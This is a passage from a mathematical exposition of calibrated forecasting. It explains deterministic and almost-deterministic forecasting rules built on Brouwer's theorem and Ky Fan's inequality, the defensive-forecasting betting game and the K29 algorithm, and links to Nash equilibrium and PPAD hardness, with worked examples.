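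The guarantee therefore involves no prediction, but the forecasts can still be informative if the weather is stable. If rain falls independently each day with probability q, the frequency of rain in every large group of days is close to q, so a low calibration score is possible only if most forecasts are also close to q. Perdomo and Recht distinguish the calculation, which requires no assumption about the future, from the belief that past rates will continue, which past data cannot establish.

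Foster and Hart suggest checking whether well-calibrated forecasters, such as the website FiveThirtyEight, balance new errors against old ones. They do not claim that these forecasters hedge deliberately, but hedging is so easy that a good calibration record is weak evidence of skill.

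## Deterministic forecasts from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem

Foster and Hart's binary rule randomises when the recorded error changes sign between two neighbouring forecasts, for example from +0.2 at 40 percent to −0.1 at 60 percent. If the recorded error changed continuously with the forecast, it would be zero at some forecast in between, and the forecaster could announce that forecast without randomising. Continuous test functions make the recorded error continuous, but they guarantee only continuous calibration. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's theorem replaces the search for a change of sign.

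### Brouwer's theorem and the variational inequality

Let C be a closed, bounded and convex set in m-dimensional space. Brouwer's theorem is that every continuous map g from C into itself has a fixed point, a point y with g(y) = y. Without convexity or continuity, a map may have no fixed point. For example, a ring is not convex, and rotating it by ten degrees moves every point. Oakes's function has no fixed point, which is possible because it is not continuous.

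The forecaster needs a version about directions. Attach to each point x of C an arrow f(x), of any length and direction, that varies continuously with x. Then C contains a point y with

f(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every x in C

At y the arrow is either zero or points straight out of C, so no step from y that stays in C has a positive component in the arrow's direction. Foster and Hart credit this result to Hartman and Stampacchia (1966). Mathematicians call such a condition a variational inequality. Ky Fan's inequality extends it to more general functions of x and y.

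On the interval from 0 to 1, the intermediate value theorem is enough. If f(0) is zero or negative, y = 0 works, because x − 0 is never negative. If f(1) is zero or positive, y = 1 works, because x − 1 is never positive. Otherwise f is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals zero at some y between them.

In higher dimensions the proof runs as follows:

1. For any point z of the space, let π(z) be the closest point of C. The map π is continuous, because it never moves two points further apart.
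2. Send each x in C to π(x + f(x)). In other words, follow the arrow from x and, if that leads out of C, return to the closest point of C. This is a continuous map from C into itself.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, some y satisfies y = π(y + f(y)).
4. For any z, the closest point satisfies (z − π(z))·(x − π(z)) ≤ 0 for every x in C. This is the fact behind the half-space in Blackwell's strategy. With z = y + f(y) and π(z) = y, it becomes f(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0.

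Brouwer's theorem also follows from the inequality. Given a continuous map g from C into itself, let f(x) = g(x) − x, and let y be a solution of the inequality for f. Setting x = g(y) gives |g(y) − y|² ≤ 0, so g(y) = y. The two results are therefore equivalent, and any general method for solving the inequality can also be used to find fixed points.

### Continuous, weak and smooth calibration

For a test function w with values between 0 and 1, the gap is the weighted sum of residuals per round:

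g(w) = (1/T) × sum over t of w(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)

A deterministic forecaster is continuously calibrated if, for every continuous w, the largest gap that any sequence of outcomes can produce tends to zero as T grows. With more than two possible outcomes, the gap is a vector, and the condition applies to its length.

Foster and Hart also express this in terms of bins with soft edges. They use continuous test functions that add up to 1 at every forecast to divide each day's residual among the bins. A forecast of 33 percent might put a third of its residual in a bin centred at 0 and two thirds in a bin centred at 50 percent. Adding up the sizes of the bins' gaps gives a calibration score that never exceeds the ordinary one, because pooling residuals from different forecasts can only increase cancellation.

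Two older definitions limit how steep the weights may be. Weak calibration, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2004, requires the gap to be at most ε from some round onwards for every test function with slope at most L. Smooth calibration was introduced in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018). For each day, it averages both the outcomes and the forecasts over all days with similar forecasts, giving more weight to closer ones. The score is the mean distance between these two averages across days.

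In an example from that paper, a forecaster gives a 30.01 percent chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99 percent chance on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The ordinary calibration score is about 0.33. The smoothed score is close to zero because it combines the two nearly equal forecasts, and 90 of the 300 days, or 30 percent, are rainy.

Weak and smooth calibration are nearly equivalent. A forecaster who meets one with error ε meets the other with error of order √ε, although going from smooth to weak also lowers the maximum slope allowed. Continuous calibration implies both, for every error ε and slope bound L at once. The terms have since changed meaning. Ji and Gu define the smooth calibration error as the largest weighted sum of residuals over all test functions with slope at most 1 and values between −1 and 1, which is closer to the original weak calibration.

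### The forecasting rule and its bound

Choose continuous test functions w₁, ..., wₖ, none of them ever negative, that add up to 1 at every forecast. For each one the forecaster keeps a running total Gᵢ of the weighted residuals, which is T times the gap. Before each round it combines the totals into a field:

f(c) = w₁(c)G₁ + w₂(c)G₂ + ... + wₖ(c)Gₖ

Here f(c) is the past error recorded near c. It varies continuously with c because the test functions do, so some forecast p satisfies f(p)·(y − p) ≤ 0 for every outcome y. The forecaster announces p, which meets the hedging condition exactly, without a random draw.

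Let S be the sum of the squared lengths of the totals. After a forecast p and an outcome y, S changes by

2 f(p)·(y − p) + (w₁(p)² + ... + wₖ(p)²) × |y − p|²

The first term is at most zero. The weights at p lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, and for yes/no events |y − p| is at most 1 too. S therefore rises by at most 1 per round and is at most T after T rounds. No single total can exceed √T in size, and dividing by T gives

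size of each gap ≤ 1/√T

After 10,000 days every gap is at most 0.01. With three or more outcomes, a residual can have length √2, so the bound is √2/√T. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just on average.

To cover all continuous tests, Foster and Hart use an infinite list of test functions that can approximate any continuous test arbitrarily closely, scaled down so that the functions sum to at most 1. Each listed test has a gap of at most a constant divided by √T. The scaling makes the constants grow along the list, so the proof gives no common rate for all continuous tests.

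A finite list is enough for all tests with slope at most 1. For yes/no events, the list can consist of tent-shaped functions centred at 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, each falling linearly from 1 at its centre to 0 at the neighbouring centres. Weighted sums of these functions approximate any such test to within 1/(2k). If the test's values lie between −1 and 1, its gap is at most √((k + 1)/T) + 1/(2k), or about 0.015 with k = 100 after a million days. The best choice of k gives a bound of order T^(−1/3). Other methods achieve a gap of order T^(−1/2) for all these tests at once, and Ji and Gu proved that this order is the best possible.

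Foster and Hart's 2018 proof is less direct and uses regression. The forecaster regresses past outcomes on quantities computed from the forecasts, such as p and w(p). The regression's prediction for today then depends on today's forecast, and by Brouwer's theorem some forecast equals the prediction based on it. If the gap for w stayed large, adding a small multiple of w(p) to every forecast would have reduced the squared error by more than the regression's guarantee allows. The forecaster has to remember only a fixed number of recent days. The forecasts can lie on a finite grid, since rounding to a nearby value barely changes any of the gaps.

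### A forecast of one third

For a yes/no event such as rain, with three tents centred at 0, 1/2 and 1, the gaps after ten days might be 0.1, −0.05 and −0.1. It has then rained more often than forecast when the forecast was near 0, and less often when it was near 1/2 or 1. Using gaps instead of totals only rescales the field. The rescaled field equals 0.1 at 0, −0.05 at 1/2 and −0.1 at 1, and is linear between these points. Between 0 and 1/2 it is 0.1 − 0.3c, which is zero at c = 1/3, so the forecaster announces 1/3.

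At a forecast of 1/3, the tent centred at 0 has weight 1/3, the tent centred at 1/2 has weight 2/3, and the third tent has weight 0. Today's residual is +2/3 if it rains and −1/3 if it does not.

| Tent centred at | Total after day 10 | Weight at 1/3 | Total if day 11 is wet | Total if day 11 is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1/3 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | −0.50 | 2/3 | −0.06 | −0.72 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
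| Sum of squares S | 2.25 | | 2.50 | 2.31 |

S rises by at most 0.25 whatever the weather. S divided by the square of the number of days is 0.0225 before the forecast and either 0.0206 or 0.0191 after it, so the average record improves in both cases.

A forecaster who randomised on the grid 0, 1/2, 1 to offset the same totals would announce 0 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 with probability 2/3. The deterministic forecast is the mean of this distribution, 1/3. Announcing the mean works here because the tent functions assign one third of its residual to the record at 0 and two thirds to the record at 1/2.

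For yes/no events, the forecaster does not need Brouwer's theorem. It uses binary search to find two neighbouring centres between which the field changes from positive to negative, then solves one linear equation.

With three outcomes the search is harder. Let the test functions be the forecast's own probabilities of rain, snow and dry weather, r, s and d, which always add up to 1. Suppose the totals, listed in the order rain, snow, dry, are (−2, 2, 0) for the rain test, (0, −3, 3) for the snow test and (6, 0, −6) for the dry test. Snow has come too often when the forecasts leaned towards rain, dry weather when they leaned towards snow, and rain when they leaned towards dry weather. The field is

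f = (6d − 2r, 2r − 3s, 3s − 6d)

The possible forecasts form a triangle. The arrow at the rain corner points toward snow, the one at snow points toward dry, and the one at dry points toward rain. No point on the triangle's edges satisfies the inequality. The field is zero only where 2r = 3s = 6d, so the forecast is 1/2 rain, 1/3 snow and 1/6 dry.

These equations are linear because there are only three tests. With tents on a fine grid, the triangle splits into many small triangles, each with its own linear formula, and the forecaster has to find the small triangle that contains the solution.

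### Why the counterexample no longer works

Suppose that in the three-tent example, from day 11 onwards, an adversary follows the rule from Oakes's argument and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half.

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.333 | 1 | +0.667 |
| 12 | 0.478 | 1 | +0.522 |
| 13 | 0.654 | 0 | −0.654 |
| 14 | 0.496 | 1 | +0.504 |
| 15 | 0.645 | 0 | −0.645 |
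| 16 | 0.512 | 0 | −0.512 |

Every residual exceeds one half in absolute value, and no forecast occurs twice. If none of these forecasts appeared in the first ten days, the ordinary calibration error rises by 3.5 in six days. But the residuals sum to only −0.12, and the three gaps shrink to 0.078, −0.029 and −0.087. Although the adversary can make each day's forecast badly wrong, the errors from forecasts on either side of one half cancel in the tent-weighted sums.

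Foster and Hart defend against this particular adversary even more simply, by announcing 50.01 percent on odd days and 49.99 percent on even days. The weather then alternates. The ordinary score is about 0.5, while a test with slope at most 1 has a gap of at most about 0.00005. The forecasting rule does not need to know which adversary it faces.

### Announcing the forecast first

The inequality f(p)·(y − p) ≤ 0 holds for every outcome y, not just on average over a random draw, so it still holds if the adversary learns p before choosing y. Foster and Hart call forecasts "leaky" when the adversary learns them in advance, which is always possible when the forecasts are deterministic.

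Continuous calibration is therefore still possible when forecasts influence the events they describe. Suppose a forecast c of traffic congestion leads some drivers to stay at home, so that congestion follows with probability 0.9 − 0.6c. A forecast of 80 percent brings congestion on 42 percent of days, and a forecast of 30 percent brings it on 72 percent. Only a forecast of about 56 percent matches the resulting probability. If the forecaster kept using values well below that, a test function concentrated on those values would give weight to mostly positive residuals, and its gap would not shrink. The forecasts must therefore be close to 56 percent on nearly all days.

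The same reasoning applies whenever outcomes depend continuously on the forecasts. A continuously calibrated forecaster finds approximate fixed points of the function that maps forecasts to outcomes, without knowing that function in advance. Foster and Hart conclude that such procedures must in general be more complex than those based on Blackwell's theorem.

### Almost deterministic forecasts for the ordinary score

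The fixed-point argument also yields ordinary calibration with very little randomness. Take a finite grid such that every possible forecast is less than δ from a grid point, and let e(d) be the average error at each grid forecast d. These errors may jump from one grid point to the next. The forecaster proceeds in three steps:

1. Use tents of radius δ to extend the errors to a continuous field F on the whole set of forecasts. At each point c, F(c) is a weighted average of the errors at grid points less than δ from c.
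2. Find a point z with F(z)·(y − z) ≤ 0 for every outcome y.
3. Draw the forecast from the grid points near z, using the weights that make up F(z) as probabilities.

Let c be the forecast drawn. The expected value of e(c) is F(z), so

expected value of e(c)·(y − c) = F(z)·(y − z) + expected value of e(c)·(z − c)

The first term on the right is at most zero. Since c is less than δ from z, the second term is at most δ times the expected length of e(c). This is the same inequality that the minimax theorem gave for lotteries over the grid, so the long-run score is again at most δ.

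The lottery now needs at most m + 1 forecasts, all within δ of the same point. For rain, snow and dry weather, that means at most three neighbouring forecasts instead of up to five scattered ones. Perchet finds this use of deterministic procedures more surprising than their existence. Foster and Hart's binary rule is already almost deterministic in this sense.

The small draw must still stay hidden for ordinary calibration. If it leaks, the resulting errors at neighbouring forecasts largely cancel under continuous tests.

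### From forecasts to Nash equilibrium

Players who meet repeatedly can forecast each other's actions and reply to the forecasts. The kind of calibration determines what they end up playing.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixed action is a best reply to the others' mixed actions, and the players randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion: a joint distribution over everyone's actions such that a player who sees only their own drawn action cannot gain by playing a different one. For example, a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other half the time, and the reverse otherwise, and neither driver gains by ignoring it.

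Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that if every player best-replies to ordinarily calibrated forecasts of the others' play, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria. This result describes average play over time, not necessarily play in any particular round.

With deterministic forecasts the conclusion applies to individual rounds. Kakade and Foster proved the first such result, and Foster and Hart simplified it. All players run the same continuously calibrated procedure, which in each round yields a forecast c of every player's mixed action. Each player then plays an approximate best reply to c that varies continuously with c. Write β(c) for the combination of these replies. The proof has three steps:

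1. The actions actually played are random draws from β(c). By the law of large numbers, the forecasts are therefore also calibrated against the mixed actions β(c) themselves.
2. Whenever the forecast is near a given c, the play is near β(c). If c and β(c) were far apart on a lasting share of rounds, some continuous test would detect it. So c is close to β(c) in nearly all rounds.
3. Applying β to both sides shows that β(c) is close to β(β(c)). The players' mixed actions are then approximate best replies to themselves, which makes them an approximate Nash equilibrium.

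If the players' replies earn within ε of the best payoff, then for any ε′ > ε, with probability one, the share of rounds in which no player could gain more than ε′ by deviating tends to 1.

Suppose the common forecast in matching pennies is that the guesser will name heads 60 percent of the time. The hider then shows mostly tails, so an accurate forecast must predict this too. The guesser sees the same forecast and names mostly tails, which contradicts the 60 percent. The forecast can come true only if both players are close to 50–50, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

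Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, but all players must use the same forecast. If they drew forecasts separately at random, they would respond to different numbers. Foster and Hart note that public random draws would also work, as would a central statistics bureau that issues the forecasts. They relate this to a general need for coordination, either in the equilibrium, as with the traffic light, or in the process that leads to it.

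### The cost of finding a fixed point

The proof of Nash equilibrium play gives no guarantee about speed, and a standard proof of Brouwer's theorem for a triangle shows why there is reason to expect difficulty. The proof divides the triangle into smaller ones and numbers the corners of the large triangle 1, 2 and 3. It then colours each vertex with the number of a corner to which the map does not bring that vertex closer. The colours can be chosen so that the three corners have different colours and no vertex on a side has the colour of the opposite corner.

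A door is an edge between colours 1 and 2. A small triangle with all three colours has one door, and any other has none or two. A walk that enters from outside and continues through each next door either leaves the large triangle through another outside door or stops in a small triangle with all three colours. The number of outside doors is odd, so at least one walk ends inside. The map moves the three vertices of that small triangle away from different corners of the large one, which a continuous map can do to points so close together only if it hardly moves them. The same argument works in any dimension, but the number of small cells grows exponentially with the dimension, and the walk may pass through a large share of them.

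PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to the following one. A short program describes a huge network in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given one end of a path in this network, the task is to find another end of a path. One always exists, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points and finding approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games are both as hard as any problem in PPAD. Hazan and Kakade define the class through the Nash equilibrium problem.

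Their reduction turns a deterministic weakly calibrated forecaster into an equilibrium finder for a two-player game:

1. The forecaster announces a distribution over pairs of actions, one for each player.
2. The algorithm computes each player's smoothed best reply to the forecast of the other, draws a pair of actions from these replies and feeds it to the forecaster as the outcome.
3. After T rounds, it picks one round at random, moves that round's forecast to a nearby grid point and returns the smoothed best replies to it.

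If the calibration error is small, forecasts are close to the replies they produce, and the returned pair is an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability above one half. A forecaster with total running time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of outcomes A would therefore imply that PPAD is contained in RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time. Few computer scientists believe that it is.

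The result does not cover the case where A is fixed, in which the number of grid cells is polynomial in 1/ε and the forecaster can search them all. It also does not cover fixed precision ε, because the reduction requires ε to be smaller than about 1/A³.

The hardness result also does not apply to randomised forecasters with ordinary calibration. The outcome in step 2 depends on the announced forecast, and ordinary calibration is not guaranteed against an adversary who has seen the draw. Peng stresses that the hardness result depends on determinism, and gives a randomised forecaster that needs only about A × log(1/ε) operations a day. Fishelson and Mohri also compute no fixed points. They weight past outcomes in proportion to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, going back in time.

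Allowing a larger error does not always make the fixed-point step easier. *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities* (2026) shows that solving variational inequalities on the cube [0, 1]^d, the set of forecasts for d separate yes/no events, is PPAD-hard even when f is linear and the permitted error is a constant. This result is for arbitrary linear f, though, and a forecaster only has to solve the inequalities that its own record produces. The forecaster may also find forecasts that work without solving the inequality every day.

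### Minimax and fixed-point procedures

Foster and Hart divide calibrated procedures into two types according to the theorem that supplies each day's forecast.

| | Minimax | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging condition | holds on average over a draw | holds for every outcome |
| Calibration | ordinary | continuous |
| Forecast known before the outcome | guarantee fails | guarantee holds |
| Daily computation | linear program | fixed point, PPAD-hard in general |
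| Play in repeated games | correlated equilibrium on average | Nash equilibrium in most rounds |

The almost deterministic procedure combines features of both by using a fixed point to achieve ordinary calibration. For yes/no events, the distinction disappears because both theorems reduce to the intermediate value theorem.

In higher dimensions, finding a suitable probability distribution over points is computationally much easier than finding a single point. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a distribution over points y such that, for every x, the average of f(y)·(x − y) is at most zero, up to a small error. Finding a single such point can be intractable for the same vector fields f. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) relates the two problems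 to games, where the single point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and the distribution to a relaxed form of correlated equilibrium.

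## Ky Fan's inequality and forecasts that no bettor can beat

The fixed-point rule finds a forecast p for which f(p)·(y − p) is at most zero for every outcome y. For a yes/no event such as rain, this product is the profit from a bet. If a ticket costs p and pays 1 when it rains, someone who buys f(p) tickets gains f(p)(y − p). The rule therefore finds a price at which the bettor cannot make a profit. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer showed in *Defensive Forecasting* that a forecaster can find such a price for any bet that varies continuously with the forecast. For more than two outcomes, the proof uses an inequality that the mathematician Ky Fan published in 1972.

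### Ky Fan's inequality

Let C be a closed, bounded and convex set, and let f(x, y) be a number that depends on two points of C. The inequality has two conditions:

- f is quasi-concave in x. For every y and every number c, the points x with f(x, y) > c form a convex set. Any linear function of x satisfies this.
- f is lower semicontinuous in y. For every x and c, the points y with f(x, y) ≤ c form a closed set. The function may drop suddenly at a point but may not jump up there.

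Then C contains a point y with

f(x, y) ≤ supremum of f(z, z) over all z in C, for every x in C

where the supremum is the smallest number that no f(z, z) exceeds.

To apply this to forecasting, let x be the true distribution of the outcome, y the forecast and f(x, y) the forecaster's expected loss. Then f(z, z) is the expected loss from a correct forecast. If that loss is at most c for every z, some single forecast has expected loss at most c whatever the true distribution is.

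The minimax theorem leads to a similar conclusion, but it needs the expected loss to be linear in the player's mixed action, which is why the player has to randomise. With Ky Fan's inequality, the player chooses a single point y, and the loss can depend on y much more irregularly. However, the inequality requires y = x to be a good reply when the opponent's choice x is known, whereas the minimax theorem only requires that some good reply exists.

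The variational inequality of the last section is the case of Ky Fan's inequality in which f(x, y) = F(y)·(x − y), where F is a continuous vector field. This function is linear in x, continuous in y and zero whenever x = y. Since Brouwer's theorem follows from the variational inequality, it also follows from Ky Fan's.

To prove the converse, let c be the supremum of f(z, z), and suppose the inequality fails. Then for every y there is some x with f(x, y) > c.

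1. For each x, let U(x) be the set of points y with f(x, y) > c. Lower semicontinuity makes U(x) open relative to C. These sets cover C, and because C is closed and bounded, finitely many of them, U(x₁), ..., U(xₖ), already cover it.
2. For each y, give xᵢ a weight proportional to the distance from y to the part of C outside U(xᵢ). The weight is positive exactly when f(xᵢ, y) > c. Let g(y) be the weighted average of the xᵢ.
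3. The map g is continuous and sends C into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem g(y) = y for some y.
4. This y is an average of points xᵢ with f(xᵢ, y) > c. By quasi-concavity, f(y, y) > c as well, which contradicts the choice of c.

### The betting game

Vovk and colleagues add a third player, a sceptic who tests the forecasts by betting against them. The sceptic starts with capital of 1, bets at the odds that the forecasts imply, and must never risk going into debt. The sceptic's capital measures the evidence against the forecaster. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

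Bets of this kind can replace ordinary statistical tests. A statistician rejects a probability distribution when an event happens that the distribution makes very unlikely. Jean Ville proved that for any event with probability below ε, the sceptic has a strategy that ends with capital of more than 1/ε whenever the event happens.

In the version of the game that produces forecasts, the sceptic moves first. Each round has three steps:

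1. The sceptic announces a bet F(y, p), which states the gain for every outcome y and every forecast p. For each p, the expected gain must be at most zero when y is drawn from p. The gain must also be lower semicontinuous in p.
2. The forecaster announces p.
3. The outcome y occurs, and the sceptic's capital changes by F(y, p).

Let φ(q, p) be the sceptic's expected gain when the forecast is p and the outcome has distribution q. It is linear in q and lower semicontinuous in p, and φ(p, p) ≤ 0 for every p. By Ky Fan's inequality, some forecast p satisfies φ(q, p) ≤ 0 for every q. Taking q to be the distribution that makes y certain gives F(y, p) ≤ 0 for every outcome y. A forecaster who announces such a p every day ensures that the sceptic's capital never grows. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk credits this result to Akimichi Takemura, who obtained it in 2004.

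The forecaster can keep the sceptic from winning on any outcome, even though a fair bet normally wins on some outcomes and loses on others, because the forecaster chooses the odds after seeing how the sceptic would bet at each price. Suppose the sceptic believes the chance of rain is 60 percent and offers to buy 10 × (0.6 − p) tickets at price p, where a negative number means selling. At a forecast of 60 percent, the sceptic buys nothing. The forecaster does not need to know anything about the weather, because they can infer the sceptic's opinion from the offer.

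For yes/no events, the bet has the form S(p)(y − p), where S(p) is the number of tickets. When S is continuous, the forecaster does not need Ky Fan's inequality:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. Each ticket then costs 1 and pays at most 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0. The sceptic then sells tickets for nothing.

The forecasts are only as good as the sceptic's test. A sceptic who wants to show that it rains more often than forecast can stake a fixed fraction of the capital on rain every day. S is then always positive, so the forecaster announces a 100 percent chance of rain every day. It never rains more often than forecast, so these useless forecasts pass the test.

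### Levin's lemma

Leonid Levin had found nearly the same result in 1976, for a single forecast of an entire infinite sequence. His test of randomness gives each sequence ω and distribution P a score t(ω, P), which is high when ω does not look like a draw from P. The score is nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, and its average under P is at most 1. A sequence drawn from P therefore scores 100 or more with probability at most 1 in 100.

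By Levin's lemma, every such test t has a distribution P such that t(ω, P) ≤ 1 for every sequence ω. Subtracting 1 from the score turns the test into a bet with an expected gain of at most zero, and this bet never wins against the forecast P.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) reproduces Levin's proof, which uses a covering theorem by Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz. Suppose the outcomes are rain, snow and dry weather, so that the possible forecasts form a triangle. The rain set consists of the forecasts at which the bet does not win if it rains, and the snow and dry sets are defined in the same way. All three sets are closed because the bet's payoff is lower semicontinuous in the forecast.

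At any forecast, the expected gain is at most zero, so the bet fails to win on at least one outcome to which the forecast gives positive probability. Each outcome has a set of forecasts at which the bet does not win on that outcome. Each corner of the triangle therefore belongs to the set for its own outcome, each side is covered by the two sets for its endpoints, and the three sets together cover the triangle. By the covering theorem, three such closed sets have a point in common, and at that forecast the bet wins on no outcome.

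The walk through doors from the last section also proves this. We colour each vertex with an outcome that has positive probability there and on which the bet does not win. The colours meet the same conditions as before, so some small triangle has vertices of all three colours. As the division becomes finer, such triangles accumulate around a point that belongs to all three sets.

Levin's lemma does not provide a usable forecaster. When applied to a universal test, which is as strict as any other test of its kind up to a constant factor, the lemma yields a distribution under which every sequence looks random. But Péter Gács proved, for a slightly different definition of such tests, that no program can compute this distribution or even approximate it from one side. The forecaster in the betting game avoids this problem because it faces one given sceptic and needs only today's forecast. Vovk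 notes that a computable betting strategy leads to a computable forecasting strategy. He also notes that Foster and Vohra's work on calibration was independent of Levin's.

### The bet behind calibration

To obtain calibration from the betting game, let the sceptic bet on a continuation of past errors. Let f(p) be the field from the last section, which combines the running totals of weighted residuals into the past error recorded near p. The sceptic bets

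F(y, p) = 2 f(p)·(y − p)

This bet is fair at every forecast, because the residual has mean zero when y is drawn from p. The bet is also continuous in p. The forecaster can therefore find a p with f(p)·(y − p) ≤ 0 for every outcome y, which is the hedging condition.

The sceptic's total profit has a simple form. Let S be the sum of the squared lengths of the totals, and let V be the sum, over all rounds and test functions, of the squared weighted residuals. Expanding the square as before shows that each round changes S by the sceptic's gain plus that round's contribution to V, so

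total profit = S − V

If the profit never rises above zero, S is at most V. With the last section's test functions and yes/no events, V is at most T, which gives the same bound as before. This sceptic may go into debt, but the forecaster's strategy does not require a limit on debt.

Vovk traces the bet to a law of large numbers that Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1929. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, residuals from different days are uncorrelated, so S and V have the same expected value. Hart's proof used the same fact to bound the noise. In the betting game, S − V is the profit from a series of fair bets, and it becomes large only if errors accumulate faster than chance would explain. The forecaster prevents any profit, so S ≤ V holds on every sequence, not just on average under the true probabilities.

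### The K29 algorithm

Vovk and colleagues named their algorithm for yes/no events K29 after Kolmogorov's result. It measures how similar two forecasts are with a kernel, such as

K(p, q) = exp(−(p − q)²/(4σ²))

which equals 1 when the forecasts are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. After n days with forecasts pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the forecaster computes the function

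S(p) = K(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + ... + K(p, pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ)

This is the sum of past residuals, weighted by how close each day's forecast was to p. It replaces the field f(p) and is different from the sum of squares in the previous argument. The formula comes from the strategy of a sceptic who spreads many small bets over overlapping bell-shaped regions of forecasts.

Perdomo and Recht find the forecast with a procedure they call anticorrelation search. If S(1) ≥ 0, the forecaster announces 1. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, it announces 0. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the forecaster repeatedly halves the interval, keeping the half where S changes sign.

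In the ten-day record from the first section, the residuals added up to +0.8 on days with a 30 percent forecast and −1.2 on days with a 70 percent forecast. With σ = 0.1, S(0) is about 0.08 and S(1) is about −0.13, so the search begins with the whole interval.

| Interval | Midpoint | S at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.147 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.744 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.609 |
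| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.4375 | +0.284 |
| 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.46875 | +0.077 |

The search converges to about 0.48, where the excess of rain after 30 percent forecasts exactly offsets the shortage after 70 percent forecasts. Ten halvings locate the zero to within 0.001.

The algorithm's guarantee covers a whole class of test functions at once. The class contains all weighted sums of kernels, w(p) = a₁K(p, q₁) + a₂K(p, q₂) + ..., and their limits. Its members have a norm, written ‖w‖, whose square is the sum of aᵢaⱼK(qᵢ, qⱼ) over all pairs i and j. For every T and every w in the class,

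|sum over t of w(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)| ≤ ‖w‖ √T

The proof tracks E, the sum over all pairs of days i and j of K(pᵢ, pⱼ) times the two days' residuals. A new forecast p with residual r adds 2rS(p) + r² to E. The first term is never positive and the second is at most 1, so E is at most T after T days. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum of residuals for any w is at most ‖w‖√E.

A bell-shaped test centred at a single forecast has norm 1, so after 10,000 days the weighted sum of residuals divided by the number of days is at most 0.01, wherever the bell is centred. Steeper tests generally have larger norms and weaker guarantees, and a test that jumps from 0 to 1 is not in the class.

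K29 does not need the last section's infinite list of test functions, since the kernel covers every test in the class. Vovk proves a more general bound, 2c‖f‖√T, where c depends on the kernel and the test f may also depend on the outcome and on other information available that day. Some kernels, including the one above, generate classes that approximate every continuous test as closely as desired, so the gap tends to zero for all continuous tests, though still at no common rate.

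The generality makes the calculation slower. On day 10,000, each evaluation of S adds up nearly 10,000 terms. If the tests are combinations of d fixed functions instead, Perdomo and Recht's forecaster keeps d running totals, and the work per evaluation no longer grows with time. They also note that an approximate zero is enough, as long as the error shrinks fast enough over time.

Vovk and colleagues ran K29 with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses. Its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides by the number of rounds plus two. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, its forecasts rose towards 1 but slowed near one half, where most of its early forecasts had been.

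### Forecasts as if they were true probabilities

Perdomo and Recht extend the hedging condition to any vector that depends on the forecast and the outcome. If no vector is longer than M, the same calculation shows that the average vector has length at most M/√T. They focus on problems where searching the interval from 0 to 1 is enough to find the forecast.

They also show that the outcomes then resemble draws from the forecasts. Suppose a quantity h(p, y), such as a cost, depends on the forecast p and the weather y, and the difference h(p, 1) − h(p, 0) is a combination of the test functions. The average of h over the actual days is then within a constant times 1/√T of the average expected if the probability of rain on each day t had really been pₜ.

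For the squared error (y − p)², the difference between the error if it rains and the error if it doesn't is 1 − 2p, so the test functions 1 and p are enough. If rain had probability p, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p). After 10,000 days, the forecaster's average squared error is within 0.032 of the average of p(1 − p), whatever the weather. The forecaster can therefore state in advance how accurate its forecasts will be, although that accuracy may be poor.

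### Bets that jump

All these defences fail against a sceptic whose bets jump as the forecast changes. Suppose the sceptic buys one ticket if the forecast is below one half and sells one otherwise. If an adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half, as in Oakes's argument, the sceptic gains at least 0.5 every day. Ky Fan's inequality does not apply because the sceptic's gain on a dry day jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 at a forecast of one half.

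The forecaster can respond by randomising. Suppose it announces 0.499 or 0.501, each with probability 1/2.

| Forecast | Sceptic's gain if it rains | Sceptic's gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | +0.501 | −0.499 |
| 0.501 | −0.499 | +0.501 |
| Expected gain | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The sceptic's expected gain is now only 0.001, and moving the two forecasts closer together makes it even smaller.

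For finitely many outcomes and any bounded bet, von Neumann's minimax theorem yields a lottery over a fine grid of forecasts that keeps the sceptic's expected gain close to zero or below, whatever the outcome. The proof uses the fact that, as in Foster and Hart's lemma, a forecaster who knew the distribution of outcomes could achieve this by choosing the nearest grid forecast. The bet need not be continuous in the forecast, because the expected gain is always linear in the lottery's probabilities.

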